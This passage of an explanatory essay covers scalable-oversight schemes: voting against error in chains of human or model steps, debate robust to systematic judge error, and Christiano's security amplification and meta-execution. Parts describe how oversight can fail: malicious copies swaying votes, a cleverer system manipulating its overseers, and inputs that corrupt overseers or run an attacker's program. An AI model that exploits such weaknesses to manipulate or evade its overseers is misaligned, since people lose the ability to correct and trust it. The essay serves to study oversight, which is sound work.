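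They show that one system is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. Suppose the result could change only if more than 1% of the judgements were false. In the simplest case, an overseer who checked 500 at random would then have less than a 1% chance of missing every false one. Chen and colleagues think it natural to expect robustness where human judgement is involved, since people make mistakes anyway. They suggest creating it by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

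### What has to come from people

In the results for trees and debates, everything needed to answer a question is either in the question or available on demand from an oracle. But if the question is what people want, much of the necessary information is in their heads, and getting it out takes time. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit that follows from this.

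Nayebi considers a group of *N* agents, some human and some artificial, who have to reach approximate agreement on *M* objectives with high probability. He measures how much they have to communicate, regardless of what they compute privately. Once *M* or *N* is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can remove the need for this communication. Christiano's toy case of a brain full of random answers illustrates why. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the answers, so somebody has to pass them on.

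At 10 bits per second, a worker can convey about 9,000 bits in 15 minutes. In principle, 112 such sessions would be enough to teach an AI system people's views on a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. A billion questions would take about 111,000 sessions, or 14 years of full-time work for one person, which a large organisation could easily afford. A model trained on human writing already has much of this information. This limit on communication would become a barrier if people's values had far more than a billion independent parts, or if every new situation raised questions that no earlier answer helped to settle.

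## Can mistakes be kept from ruining a long chain of human steps?

The proofs about trees of workers assume that nobody makes a mistake. Suppose instead that each worker gets her step wrong 1% of the time, independently of everyone else, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that *n* steps all go right is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A clerk who takes ten seconds per step would, on average, make her first mistake after about 17 minutes.

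Some computations are less fragile than this. If a worker needs only one yes from her two helpers, and both should say yes, she will still get the right answer if one wrongly says no. But in any tree, a mistake by the worker at the top can make the final answer wrong. Ought points out that she can reduce her responsibility by delegating most of the task, but that she can still split the question badly or fail to say how far others can rely on her answer.

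### Voting on every step

The obvious remedy is to give each step to several people and take the majority answer. With three people, a step goes wrong only if at least two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With five, at least three have to err, and the probability falls to about 0.00001. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds.

| Workers on each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
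|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 3 | 97% | 74% | practically zero |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A chain of a million steps needs only four more workers on each step than a chain of a thousand to keep the chance of success at 99%, as long as the workers vote after every step. If three people each went through 1,000 steps alone and then compared their final answers, almost certainly none of them would be right.

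A vote among a few people can remove most independent errors, even if each person errs on 1% of steps, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose everyone errs in the same way on 0.1% of steps, perhaps because an instruction is ambiguous. The chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is then at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many people vote. In a million steps we should expect a thousand such mistakes.

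### How the computing offices checked their work

Before electronic computers, offices full of people did long calculations for a living and had to deal with both kinds of error. *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001) traces the practice to the mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut, who recruited two friends to help him predict the return of Halley's comet. They worked at one table for nearly five months, and their predicted date was 31 days off. Later, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had a few mathematicians reduce the calculation of nineteen volumes of tables to additions and subtractions, and hired about eighty people to do them. Most had been servants to the aristocracy and knew only basic arithmetic.

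The Mathematical Tables Project worked in much the same way. It began in New York in 1938 as a scheme to create jobs, and at one point employed 450 people. Most of its human computers knew little arithmetic, and Grier reports that some thwarted the calculations. Gertrude Blanch, who directed the mathematics, therefore devised self-checking methods like those used in bookkeeping. According to the US National Security Agency, one group of workers did the calculations, another checked them, and readers found few if any errors in the published tables.

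*A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes the checks in more detail. One of them is differencing, which is easiest to see with square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 differ by 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and each of those differences is 2 more than the one before. If somebody writes 26 instead of 25, the differences between the differences change from 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 3, 0, 3, which shows where the error is. The differences between logarithms shrink smoothly instead of staying constant, but a mistake disrupts the pattern in the same way.

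Another check used the two sets of natural logarithms (ln) that the Project published, one for whole numbers and one for the same numbers divided by 10,000. Each logarithm in the first set had to exceed its partner in the second by 4 ln 10. The workers added the entries in each set in groups of ten and checked that matching sums differed by 40 ln 10, or about 92.1. They also compared about 80,000 of their values with Thompson's separate table of decimal logarithms, after multiplying his values by ln 10. They found no errors in either table.

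However, the Project took its first values from an existing table by Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, who had spent six years on it. The table first appeared in 1778. Thirteen of its values were wrong within the first 20 decimal places. Since it had more than 3,000 entries, the error rate was roughly 0.4% at most, and Roegel attributes most or all of the thirteen to typographical errors rather than faulty calculation. This rate is for finished, printed numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how often a person slips in a single addition, and the 1% in the table above is only an illustration.

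Wolfram's mistakes also show how one error can spread to many results. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the Project used this rule for most numbers that Wolfram had left out. One of his thirteen faulty values was for 829. If the Project had relied on it, the logarithms of more than a hundred multiples of 829 would have been wrong too. A second group repeating the additions would have got the same wrong results. The sums of ten would also have agreed, because one set of logarithms came from the other by subtraction. Differencing would have exposed the error, because the neighbouring entries did not depend on 829, and the comparison with Thompson would have exposed it too. VanderLeest writes in *Human Computers* that errors did spread this way from one book of tables to the next, and that by the 1800s ships were running aground because of them.

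Calculating a number in a different way can therefore catch mistakes that repeating the same calculation misses. This works for logarithms because exact relations connect them. It is much harder to find such a relation for checking the judgement that a new dam treats the people downstream fairly.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Whoever counts the votes may also count them wrongly. Von Neumann addressed this problem in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published as a paper in 1956), which consider machines in which every part, including the parts that take votes, sometimes fails. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" instead of an accident from outside. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he guessed a solution existed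 because animal brains reliably carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

His solution was never to let a result depend on one copy. In terms of clerks, suppose that a thousand slips of paper all carry the answer to the same yes-or-no question, and that 10% of them are wrong. A thousand vote-counters each draw three slips at random and write down the majority answer on a new slip, but each counter has a 1% chance of writing the opposite of what she should. If *η* is the fraction of wrong slips and *ε* is the counters' error rate, the fraction of wrong slips after a round is

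*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

on average. With these numbers it falls from 10% to 3.7%, then to 1.4%, and settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below the counters' own error rate, but it doesn't grow either, so the answer survives as long as the counters go on repeating the procedure. (Stored answers need the same care, because, as Gács (1986) notes, information kept anywhere during a computation is subject to decay.)

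If the counters err 20% of the time, the fraction of wrong slips instead rises each round until half the slips are marked yes and half no, and the answer is lost. Correction works only when the error rate is below 1/6. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) reports that Hajek and Weller later found the same limit for any tree-shaped circuit whose parts take three inputs. Below the limit, the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation, as *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) notes in a comparison with its own networks of simplified neurons.

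Workers can be much less accurate than this if the vote-counting is perfect. In an interview on Web of Stories, a researcher who had von Neumann as a consultant recalls trying to build a reliable computer from units that were right only slightly more than half the time. If people are right 51% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of about 13,500 of them will be right 99% of the time.

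### Agreeing on an answer

Von Neumann dealt with errors in yes-or-no answers, where one of the two is right. Most questions in a tree of people have many acceptable answers, and the worst failures are not careless mistakes. Christiano writes in *Universality and security amplification* that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He uses the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining several copies of such a person into a group that would act destructively on, say, only one day in a billion.

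Iterated amplification needs something like this because it makes its own failures more common. Suppose each round combines ten calls to the current model, each call fails with probability *ε*, and one failed call spoils the result. The new model then fails with probability about 10*ε*. A model that starts with one failure in a million calls would fail about 63% of the time after six rounds and almost always after seven. If three independent copies of the combined system vote at the end of each round, and good answers are always counted as matching, the failure rate becomes about 3 × (10*ε*)², or 300*ε*². That is less than *ε* as long as *ε* is below 1/300. Voting would therefore make a model that fails once in a thousand calls more reliable with every round, but it wouldn't stop one that fails once in a hundred from getting worse.

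In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then says which of the three proposals it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. If two copies are malicious, the scheme fails, but this is rare when *ε* is small. The usual danger is a group with one malicious copy and two good ones, which has about a 3*ε* chance of being drawn. Choosing at random among that group's proposals would pick the malicious one a third of the time, so the overall chance of failure would be about *ε*, no better than asking one copy. The discussion helps only if good copies can recognise good proposals more often than chance.

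It may not be possible to keep mistakes from ruining a long chain of human steps. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If copies with different good answers can't tell that the others are good too, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. Long projects are harder still. Three architects may have three sound plans for a hospital, each justifying a different first step. Once the group has chosen one architect's first step, the other two can't check her work or replace her unless all three have worked out a shared plan.

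The copies also need to be about equally capable. A malicious superintelligence that had to win over two honest people would probably succeed. Even a slightly cleverer malicious copy could tip the choice between the two good proposals toward whichever had a flaw that the others couldn't see. Each round of voting also loses some capability, because the copies spend time discussing and voting that they could have spent on the question. If a round of amplification makes failures ten times as common and a round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer, one round of voting cancels the added failures from two rounds of amplification. The method then makes progress only if those two rounds of amplification gain more capability than the one round of voting loses. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that this could be achieved.

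All of this assumes that copies fail at random, regardless of the question. If a particular question makes most copies fail, asking more of them makes the group more likely to fail. Christiano treats this as a separate problem. The next section covers the case where questions are designed to mislead a worker.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (November 2025) showed how well voting can work when its assumptions hold. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves with *D* disks, or 1,048,575 with 20. Earlier that year, other researchers had found that leading language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks,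 after which their success rate fell to zero.

MAKER, the system built by Meyerson and colleagues, makes a fresh call to a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. The model receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which go into the prompt for the next call. That call needs no other record of earlier steps, just as a clerk can take over a calculation from another by reading a note.

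MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong calls give the same answer, a model with an error rate of *e* chooses the wrong move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *e*)/*e*)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was about 1 in 1,000. If a move needed a two-vote lead to be chosen, the system would pick the wrong move about once in a million steps and complete the puzzle only about 35% of the time. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts this to about one wrong move in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

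Requiring a lead also takes fewer votes on average than asking a fixed number of people. If each worker has an error rate of 1%, nine votes per step give a 99% chance of completing a million steps. A required lead of four votes gives the same chance with an average of 4.1 votes per step, because the workers nearly always agree and voting can stop early.

The errors were not perfectly independent. When a reply ran to more than about 700 tokens, the model was often reasoning in circles, and its error rate rose to around 10%. MAKER therefore discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without the filter, there were many more such steps than the one or two expected in the whole run if errors had been independent.

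One step still took 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13, but some calls read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 instead. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong replies that give this same illegal move but describe the resulting position differently. MAKER counted these as separate answers, so the wrong votes were split.

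Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. The sample was too small to rule out rare steps that the model always gets wrong. If one step in 100,000 were like that, a sample of 10,000 would miss them all about nine times out of ten, yet a million-step run would contain about ten. The full run is better evidence, since no wrong answer won the vote at any step.

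The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (thinking of a plan) from execution (following it), and they supplied the plan. Every step has exactly one right answer, so correct responses are identical and a computer can count the votes. The whole position fits in three short lists. The right answers were also known in advance, so the team could measure the error rate and choose *k* before paying for a million steps. A short program could solve the puzzle without a language model.

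In a smaller experiment, the agents voted on how to split a multiplication as well as on the results. They always got the right answer for two five-digit numbers, and 95% of the time for two six-digit numbers. This goes somewhat beyond following a plan, but multiplication also has known procedures and one right answer. A later section covers tasks that have neither.

The method also depends on very small steps. If each worker makes *m* moves before anyone votes, two workers' answers match only if all *m* moves match, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with *m*. Someone who spends 15 minutes writing a paragraph about the risks of a dam makes hundreds of small choices, so no other worker will write the same paragraph. To count votes on paragraphs, somebody has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest a language model could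 do this, but its mistakes would affect every vote.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A systematic error is one that people tend to make on a certain kind of question. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, a test for it is right 95% of the time, and someone tests positive. Many people will say she is probably ill, although the chance is only about 2%. If 70% of people get this wrong, a majority vote of three people will be wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 will almost always be wrong.

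HCH is especially exposed to this because it consists of copies of one person. The copies can correct each other's random mistakes, but if that person has a false belief, every copy has it. Using different people would help only where they make different mistakes. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* contains a similar result for networks of artificial neurons, where replacing each unit with several copies does not make the network more tolerant of systematic errors.

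Training increases the difference between random and systematic errors. If a person scores a model's answers and gives a random wrong score 1% of the time, the average score of any answer changes by at most 1% of the scale, so training still discourages terrible answers. But if she always overrates confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident.

AI workers may be worse than people in this respect. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems which share weights, data and training will make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do. Training also tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving the ones people are least likely to catch. Even correct pieces of work can add up to false confidence if people wrongly treat them as independent evidence. Suppose five reviews of a system each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous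 flaw. All five will miss it one time in 100,000 if the reviews are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spot.

Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute regard systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a way to make debate withstand some of it. The post assumes that people answer at most a small fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, as before. Bob may now also overrule the human judge on a set of questions he chooses, as long as the set contains at most a fraction *ε* of all questions. Whenever the debate depends on one of these questions, Bob decides the answer.

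If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size. An argument for the dam that rests on a single judgement about the rock beneath it would fail, because Bob would overrule that judgement. Alice needs support from enough different judgements that he can't overrule them all. A majority vote among several people, which Chen and colleagues suggested for making a computation robust, does not give this protection, because the majority can also be wrong.

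A list of every answer that Bob wants to overrule would be far too long to write down. The post's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question for the human judge comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether Bob may overrule the answer. The overseers also ask Cliff about randomly drawn questions, to check that he doesn't let Bob overrule too many answers. Cliff must therefore work out in advance where people are likely to go wrong, which could be very hard. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power, although the post suggests that some of it might.

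A bigger difficulty is choosing which questions to measure *ε* on. People may be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could end up asking very odd questions, all from the remaining 1%. Every human answer in the debate could then be wrong even though the assumption was true. The overseers can see which questions the debaters ask and could measure *ε* on those instead, but then they would have to assume that people are rarely wrong about questions unlike any they have met before.

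The rule may also give Bob too much power. One reader of the post imagined a debate about one computer program, with a judge who could always tell whether a program would eventually stop. The questions that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them and win even when Alice was right. The same could happen in a debate about one dam if *ε* is a fraction of all the questions people might face.

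Another reader asked how anyone could measure *ε* when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often their answers differ from the ordinary ones. This finds only the errors that more time and expertise would correct. The other reply was to raise *ε* until the AI systems can no longer do useful work, and then lower it slightly. That would give as much protection as possible while keeping the systems useful, which may be less than people's actual errors require.

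## Does a system built from people keep their judgement?

Even if voting has removed every mistake, a tree of honest, well-meaning workers might still give answers that none of them would approve of. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in a 2018 critique of iterated amplification, to which Paul Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky argued that if you train good people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, and none of them can see what the whole is doing, their goodness doesn't make the program it runs good.

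Yudkowsky reached this conclusion by reversing Searle's argument about the Chinese room. He thinks the room could understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't, but that the man's other qualities would then have as little effect on the room as his ignorance of Chinese does. If somebody passes in a menu and asks what the room would like to eat, the man's taste in food makes no difference to the order.

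Yudkowsky asked Christiano what an amplified system would look like if people did all the work themselves. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and none of them has an overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Letting the workers break the rules wouldn't help much. A clerk following the add-one table could refuse to write a 1, but she doesn't know whether the number is a patient's dose or the range of a missile, so she can't judge whether refusing would be right. In Yudkowsky's view, an agent's values apply only to what the agent understands.

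The Turing machine is a counterexample to the rule that a system of good parts is always good, but it doesn't show that the parts' values never carry over to the system. When a planner asks separate people about the costs and risks of a transit system and then weighs their answers, her values clearly affect the result. Yudkowsky allowed that some narrower rule might be true, and asked Christiano to state it.

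### An invention beyond any one worker

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something an amplified system couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of those changes (the Hessian).

Suppose a network has only one parameter, *w*, and its error is *w*², so the slope of the error is 2*w*. At *w* = 3 the slope is 6, and at *w* = 3.001 it is 6.002, so the slope rises by 2 for each unit of *w*. Dividing 6 by 2 gives 3, and reducing *w* by 3 takes it to 0, where the error is smallest. The slope alone would not show how far to move. With a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, but comparing slopes at nearby points can find a good move without computing them all.

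In Yudkowsky's case, each worker starts her day knowing only arithmetic, is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, and then stops for good. He picked Hessian-free optimisation because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it. Thinking of a car's acceleration can give people a feel for a second derivative, but he doubted that any such comparison would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. Even if one existed, that person would be very unlikely to think of it.

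His workers could do the sums in the example above, subtracting 6 from 6.002 and dividing by 0.001, without knowing that the numbers were slopes or that anyone was training a network. But he couldn't see how they would come up with the method.

One answer is that strong HCH can run any program, so if some AI program could invent the method, the workers could run that program. Yudkowsky ruled this out when he set the challenge. The workers would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", and they couldn't tell whether the AI program had good goals.

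### Simulating or understanding

If the workers in an amplification system simulate a program, they can in principle get any answer a computer could, but their judgement has no influence on it. Their judgement can influence the answer if they take only steps they understand, but then there may be answers they never reach. In all the proofs about what HCH can compute, the workers simulate a program.

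Many real procedures would mix mechanical steps with steps that use judgement. Suppose a tree of workers chooses a chess move by following different lines of play. The workers in the middle only compare scores and pass the best one up, which a 4-gram table could do. The workers at the bottom use their knowledge of chess to judge who stands better in a position. The move depends on those judgements and on the search procedure, and hardly at all on the character of the workers in the middle.

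A participant in a later discussion with Christiano argued that amplification only replaces the problem of making an AI system safe with that of choosing the right plan for combining many small pieces of work, which looked just as hard to him. He used tree search as an example. If the workers do their jobs faithfully, the result depends on whether tree search was the right method and whether the scores at the bottom are good. He may be right about the difficulty, but people can at least read and criticise a plan written down in advance, whereas in amplification the workers make up most of the plan as they go along.

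### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that a system of good parts isn't automatically good. He argued that harm comes from particular optimisation pressures, where something in the system searches for whatever scores best and the best-scoring result is harmful. Suppose a thousand workers each write an argument for building a dam, and the tree keeps whichever one persuades most readers. The tree has selected for persuasiveness instead of truth, even though nobody lied. Christiano's plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search, and repeat.

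That is the narrower rule Yudkowsky asked for, but it leaves open which ways of combining people are safe, and whether the safe ones are powerful enough. Yudkowsky's example of an unsafe one was a system that breeds and selects candidate answers to find those the workers approve of most. He expected a system much cleverer than its workers to find answers that manipulated them. Christiano agreed that good workers can carry out a harmful search, and that this would put them "back to square one".

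His next reply is about what people would conclude if they had enough time. He had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo's network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns to predict the search's results. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps the process aimed at winning.

He then imagined a network that plays a little better the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to produce directly the state the first would reach after 100 rounds. The second can continue from that state, and a third can learn from the second in the same way. If none of them is trained on the results of games, they can only reach sooner whatever evaluation the first network would eventually have reached, which might be mediocre. A tree of people has no outside check on its judgements either, so it can be only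 as wise as its members would become by thinking for longer.

Christiano accepted this, but didn't think it was a strong objection. He believes that people will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time.

Yudkowsky was willing to believe this of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But the training method limits each person to about a day, because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. As he understood the plan, the early models would also be less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

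Short lives can stop progress on a problem as well as slow it. If it takes five days to absorb what others have found out, someone with a week has two days left to add to it, but someone with four days never adds anything, and neither do any successors who also have four days. Another participant in the discussion about tree search compared such workers with alchemists, who could pass on what they had learned but were still limited by the length of a life. This participant thought a week might be long enough for useful research, but that half an hour would be far more constraining. The participant who had raised tree search could imagine a scientist needing the whole week just to catch up.

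Christiano answered that no single worker has to absorb everything. A theory might be "whatever satisfies conditions A and B", with one worker responsible for A and another for B. That would work for some theories, but the alchemist's problem remains if seeing what follows from A and B requires thinking about both at once.

Judging whether the tree's answers are good enough also requires a standard. One suggestion is to compare them with the answers a group of people would reach if they discussed the same question in a safe and supportive place for as long as they wanted. Nobody could hold such a discussion for most of the questions that matter. The critic who considered this standard also thought it unlikely in advance that any particular scheme for dividing up thought would meet it.

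Christiano concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and that experiments could help to settle this. He hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results, rather than test the invention of Hessian-free optimisation itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He already had some informal evidence from a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it, where he found it very hard to get stuck.

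The game mostly tests the first few splits because the full trees are far too large to write out. So a task can look easy to divide until somebody reaches the hard part. Even if an experiment succeeded, it might show that workers who see only small pieces got the right answer without showing that their values influenced it.

Christiano argued that people can divide up anything they can state formally, because they can share out the symbols and the rules, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster. For example, the rules of calculus would let workers who had never heard of it find the slope of any ordinary formula. But he recognised that people who are only manipulating symbols may not be able to tell whether a theory is simply making predictions or is itself pursuing some goal.

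### Imperfect copies

The trained system wouldn't contain any people, only models that imitate them. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the proposal, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. Ordinary training doesn't offer that assurance. A developer who wants a program to solve Rubik's cubes can easily test whether it does, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would write the program without the phone signals, as the programmer would.

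But imitating people exactly may be harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from the player's. Yudkowsky expected that a system able to imitate people exactly would have to be more capable than any of them, and so would be dangerous before anyone could use it to make AI safe.

The protection an imperfect copy gives depends on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever. A copy that people can't tell from the original is less reassuring, because it might differ in every way they can't detect.

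Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer, itself produced by amplification, examine how each model reached its answers, and to look for situations where a model was likely to behave badly. He considered both tasks hard, and said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

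### Inputs that change a worker's mind

Even a real person with good values may stop acting on them after reading certain messages. Christiano calls a worker corrigible if she cooperates with whoever is asking, by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack is a series of messages that makes her stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that she ought to sabotage the project. A vote among copies of her doesn't help, because every copy would read the same argument.

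The obvious precaution is to show each worker less. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes high-bandwidth overseers, who take in a lot at once, from low-bandwidth overseers, who see only a little. It interprets Christiano as believing that high-bandwidth overseers would be so open to attack that they would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds. Low-bandwidth overseers are safer, but before training can start, somebody has to find an effective and corrigible way to split tasks into very small pieces.

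Christiano calls the goal security amplification, which means combining corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. *Universality and security amplification* argues that this is possible. Suppose we can measure the complexity of a question, and the simplest attack on one person has complexity *k*ᴬ. Suppose also that people can keep splitting questions into simpler ones, down to some basic level *k*⁰ that is lower than *k*ᴬ. Whenever a question is complex enough to contain an attack, the group splits it until every piece is too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

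To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing questions at random by a mixture of methods, such as writing random letters or thinking of events in his life. If *µ*(*Q*) is the probability of choosing question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is −log *µ*(*Q*). With base-2 logarithms, a question he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing has a complexity of 10 bits.

Half the time, he picks a question, imagines how he would answer it, and chooses one of the subquestions that come up. This is meant to make subquestions simpler than the questions they come from. "When did it happen?" could come up in answering whether some event helped to cause the Great Depression, whether it was a result of the Spanish flu, and many other questions. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion gets at least 1/32 of the probability of each question it could come from. If it could come from 100 equally likely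 questions, it is at least three times as likely as any one of them, which makes it about 1.6 bits simpler. With fewer than 32, this argument doesn't show that it is simpler. So a subquestion has to leave out enough that a reader couldn't easily guess which question it came from.

The remaining step is to show that the simplest questions are safe. A person writing one question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a year of full-time work, so ten people could produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as they would by choosing questions at random. He therefore thinks it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if that many random questions included an attack on a careful, well-informed overseer, but he would feel quite unsafe with 10³⁰.

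Those numbers correspond to about 27 bits and 100 bits. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character. If his random questions were about as predictable, the tests would cover questions of up to 27 characters, such as "Is the rock below it solid?", and the level at which he feels unsafe would be a sentence of 100 characters. The comparison is rough, and Christiano is sure that someone will find a better definition of complexity, but it suggests how little a worker might be allowed to read.

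### Meta-execution

Christiano's procedure for keeping inputs this small is called meta-execution. A worker receives a pointer to a user's message instead of the message itself. For example, she might be asked what an agent in state #1 should do after receiving message #2, where #1 and #2 are pointers. She can open a pointer, create a helper, send a helper a message that may contain pointers, or reply. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses part of a budget she shares with her helpers, and when it runs out she has to reply at once. Meta-execution is a form of strong HCH in which the workers also have to decide how to interpret the question and how to approach it.

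Christiano tests the idea on a worker who goes wrong whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a sentence contains that phrase, meta-execution might show one worker only the word "not" and another only "solitaire", while a third learns that the sentence says #3 doesn't have property #4. Together they can work out what the sentence means without any of them reading all of it.

A worker might still write the phrase in her own message. Christiano suggests that workers vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't control exactly what the next worker reads. The attacker then has to create a situation in which workers are likely to produce the phrase anyway, which should be much harder. This defence doesn't require anyone to discover the dangerous phrase, which is important because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders.

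Arguments that are more convincing than they should be are harder to deal with, because somebody eventually has to judge them. Instead of reading a whole argument, a worker could check only whether one claim follows from two others, and other workers could review the steps that led to the verdict. A bad argument might still survive that review and every further level of review. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that anyone should call such an argument unreasonable. But his failure to find one is weak evidence about what a much more capable system could construct.

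Christiano later added a note that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. One difficulty is that the tree is universal, so it can run a program contained in an attacker's message. If it does, each worker sees only a state, a symbol and two pointers, as in the method for running a Turing machine with pointers. Nothing she reads could corrupt her, but the tree as a whole still carries out the attacker's program.

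Computer security offers a precedent. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who gains a little control over which instruction a computer runs next can join fragments of the victim's own software, each there for a legitimate purpose, into a new program. To prevent the equivalent in a tree of people, the workers would have to refuse to run programs they didn't understand. But the proofs of universality depend on the workers being willing to run any program.

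### What small pieces leave out

Restricting inputs also stops people from using some of what they know. The researcher Wei Dai gives the example of translation. Someone who has learned French by reading and hearing a lot of it can translate a sentence, but can't write down everything she relies on to do so. A worker who is shown only single words will translate *Il a posé un lapin à Marie* as "He put a rabbit to Marie", while a French speaker who reads the whole sentence knows it means that he didn't turn up for their date.

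Christiano would split the task anyway and accept the loss. The quality of translation would fall from round to round until the system knew no French and could only recommend looking words up in a dictionary. *Universality and security amplification* describes the result as an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. (At 30 seconds each, people would need about 4,200 years of full-time work to answer them all, which a large organisation could afford.)

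He argues that this might be acceptable because French is a matter of fact that an AI system can relearn from the outside world, including from French speakers. The overseer only has to supply a good way of using such information. So the important question is whether enough copies of someone who had never learned French could still form groups as clever as we like.

This answer works better for French than for judgement. A person's sense that a contract is unfair may also have come from many cases she can't list, and she may have to read the whole contract to use it. A French translation can be checked against many translated books, but the only evidence about whether people would find a contract unfair is how they react to contracts. The system could treat those reactions as outside information and consult people who had read the whole contract. Those people would then be open to attack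 again, and Christiano acknowledges that the system would have to weigh the benefits of such information against its risks.

If the billion answers were enough, they would offer a way out of Yudkowsky's dilemma. A system could look them up repeatedly to produce reasoning of any complexity, much as a clerk can carry out any computation using the thirty entries of U₁₅,₂. Unlike the clerk's entries, each would be a person's considered answer to a question she understood. Christiano calls such a set of questions a core for reasoning, and thinks finding a small one is an important problem. If amplification works well, he thinks the core is about equally likely to be one we can write down and understand or a messy one that a model has learned from people.

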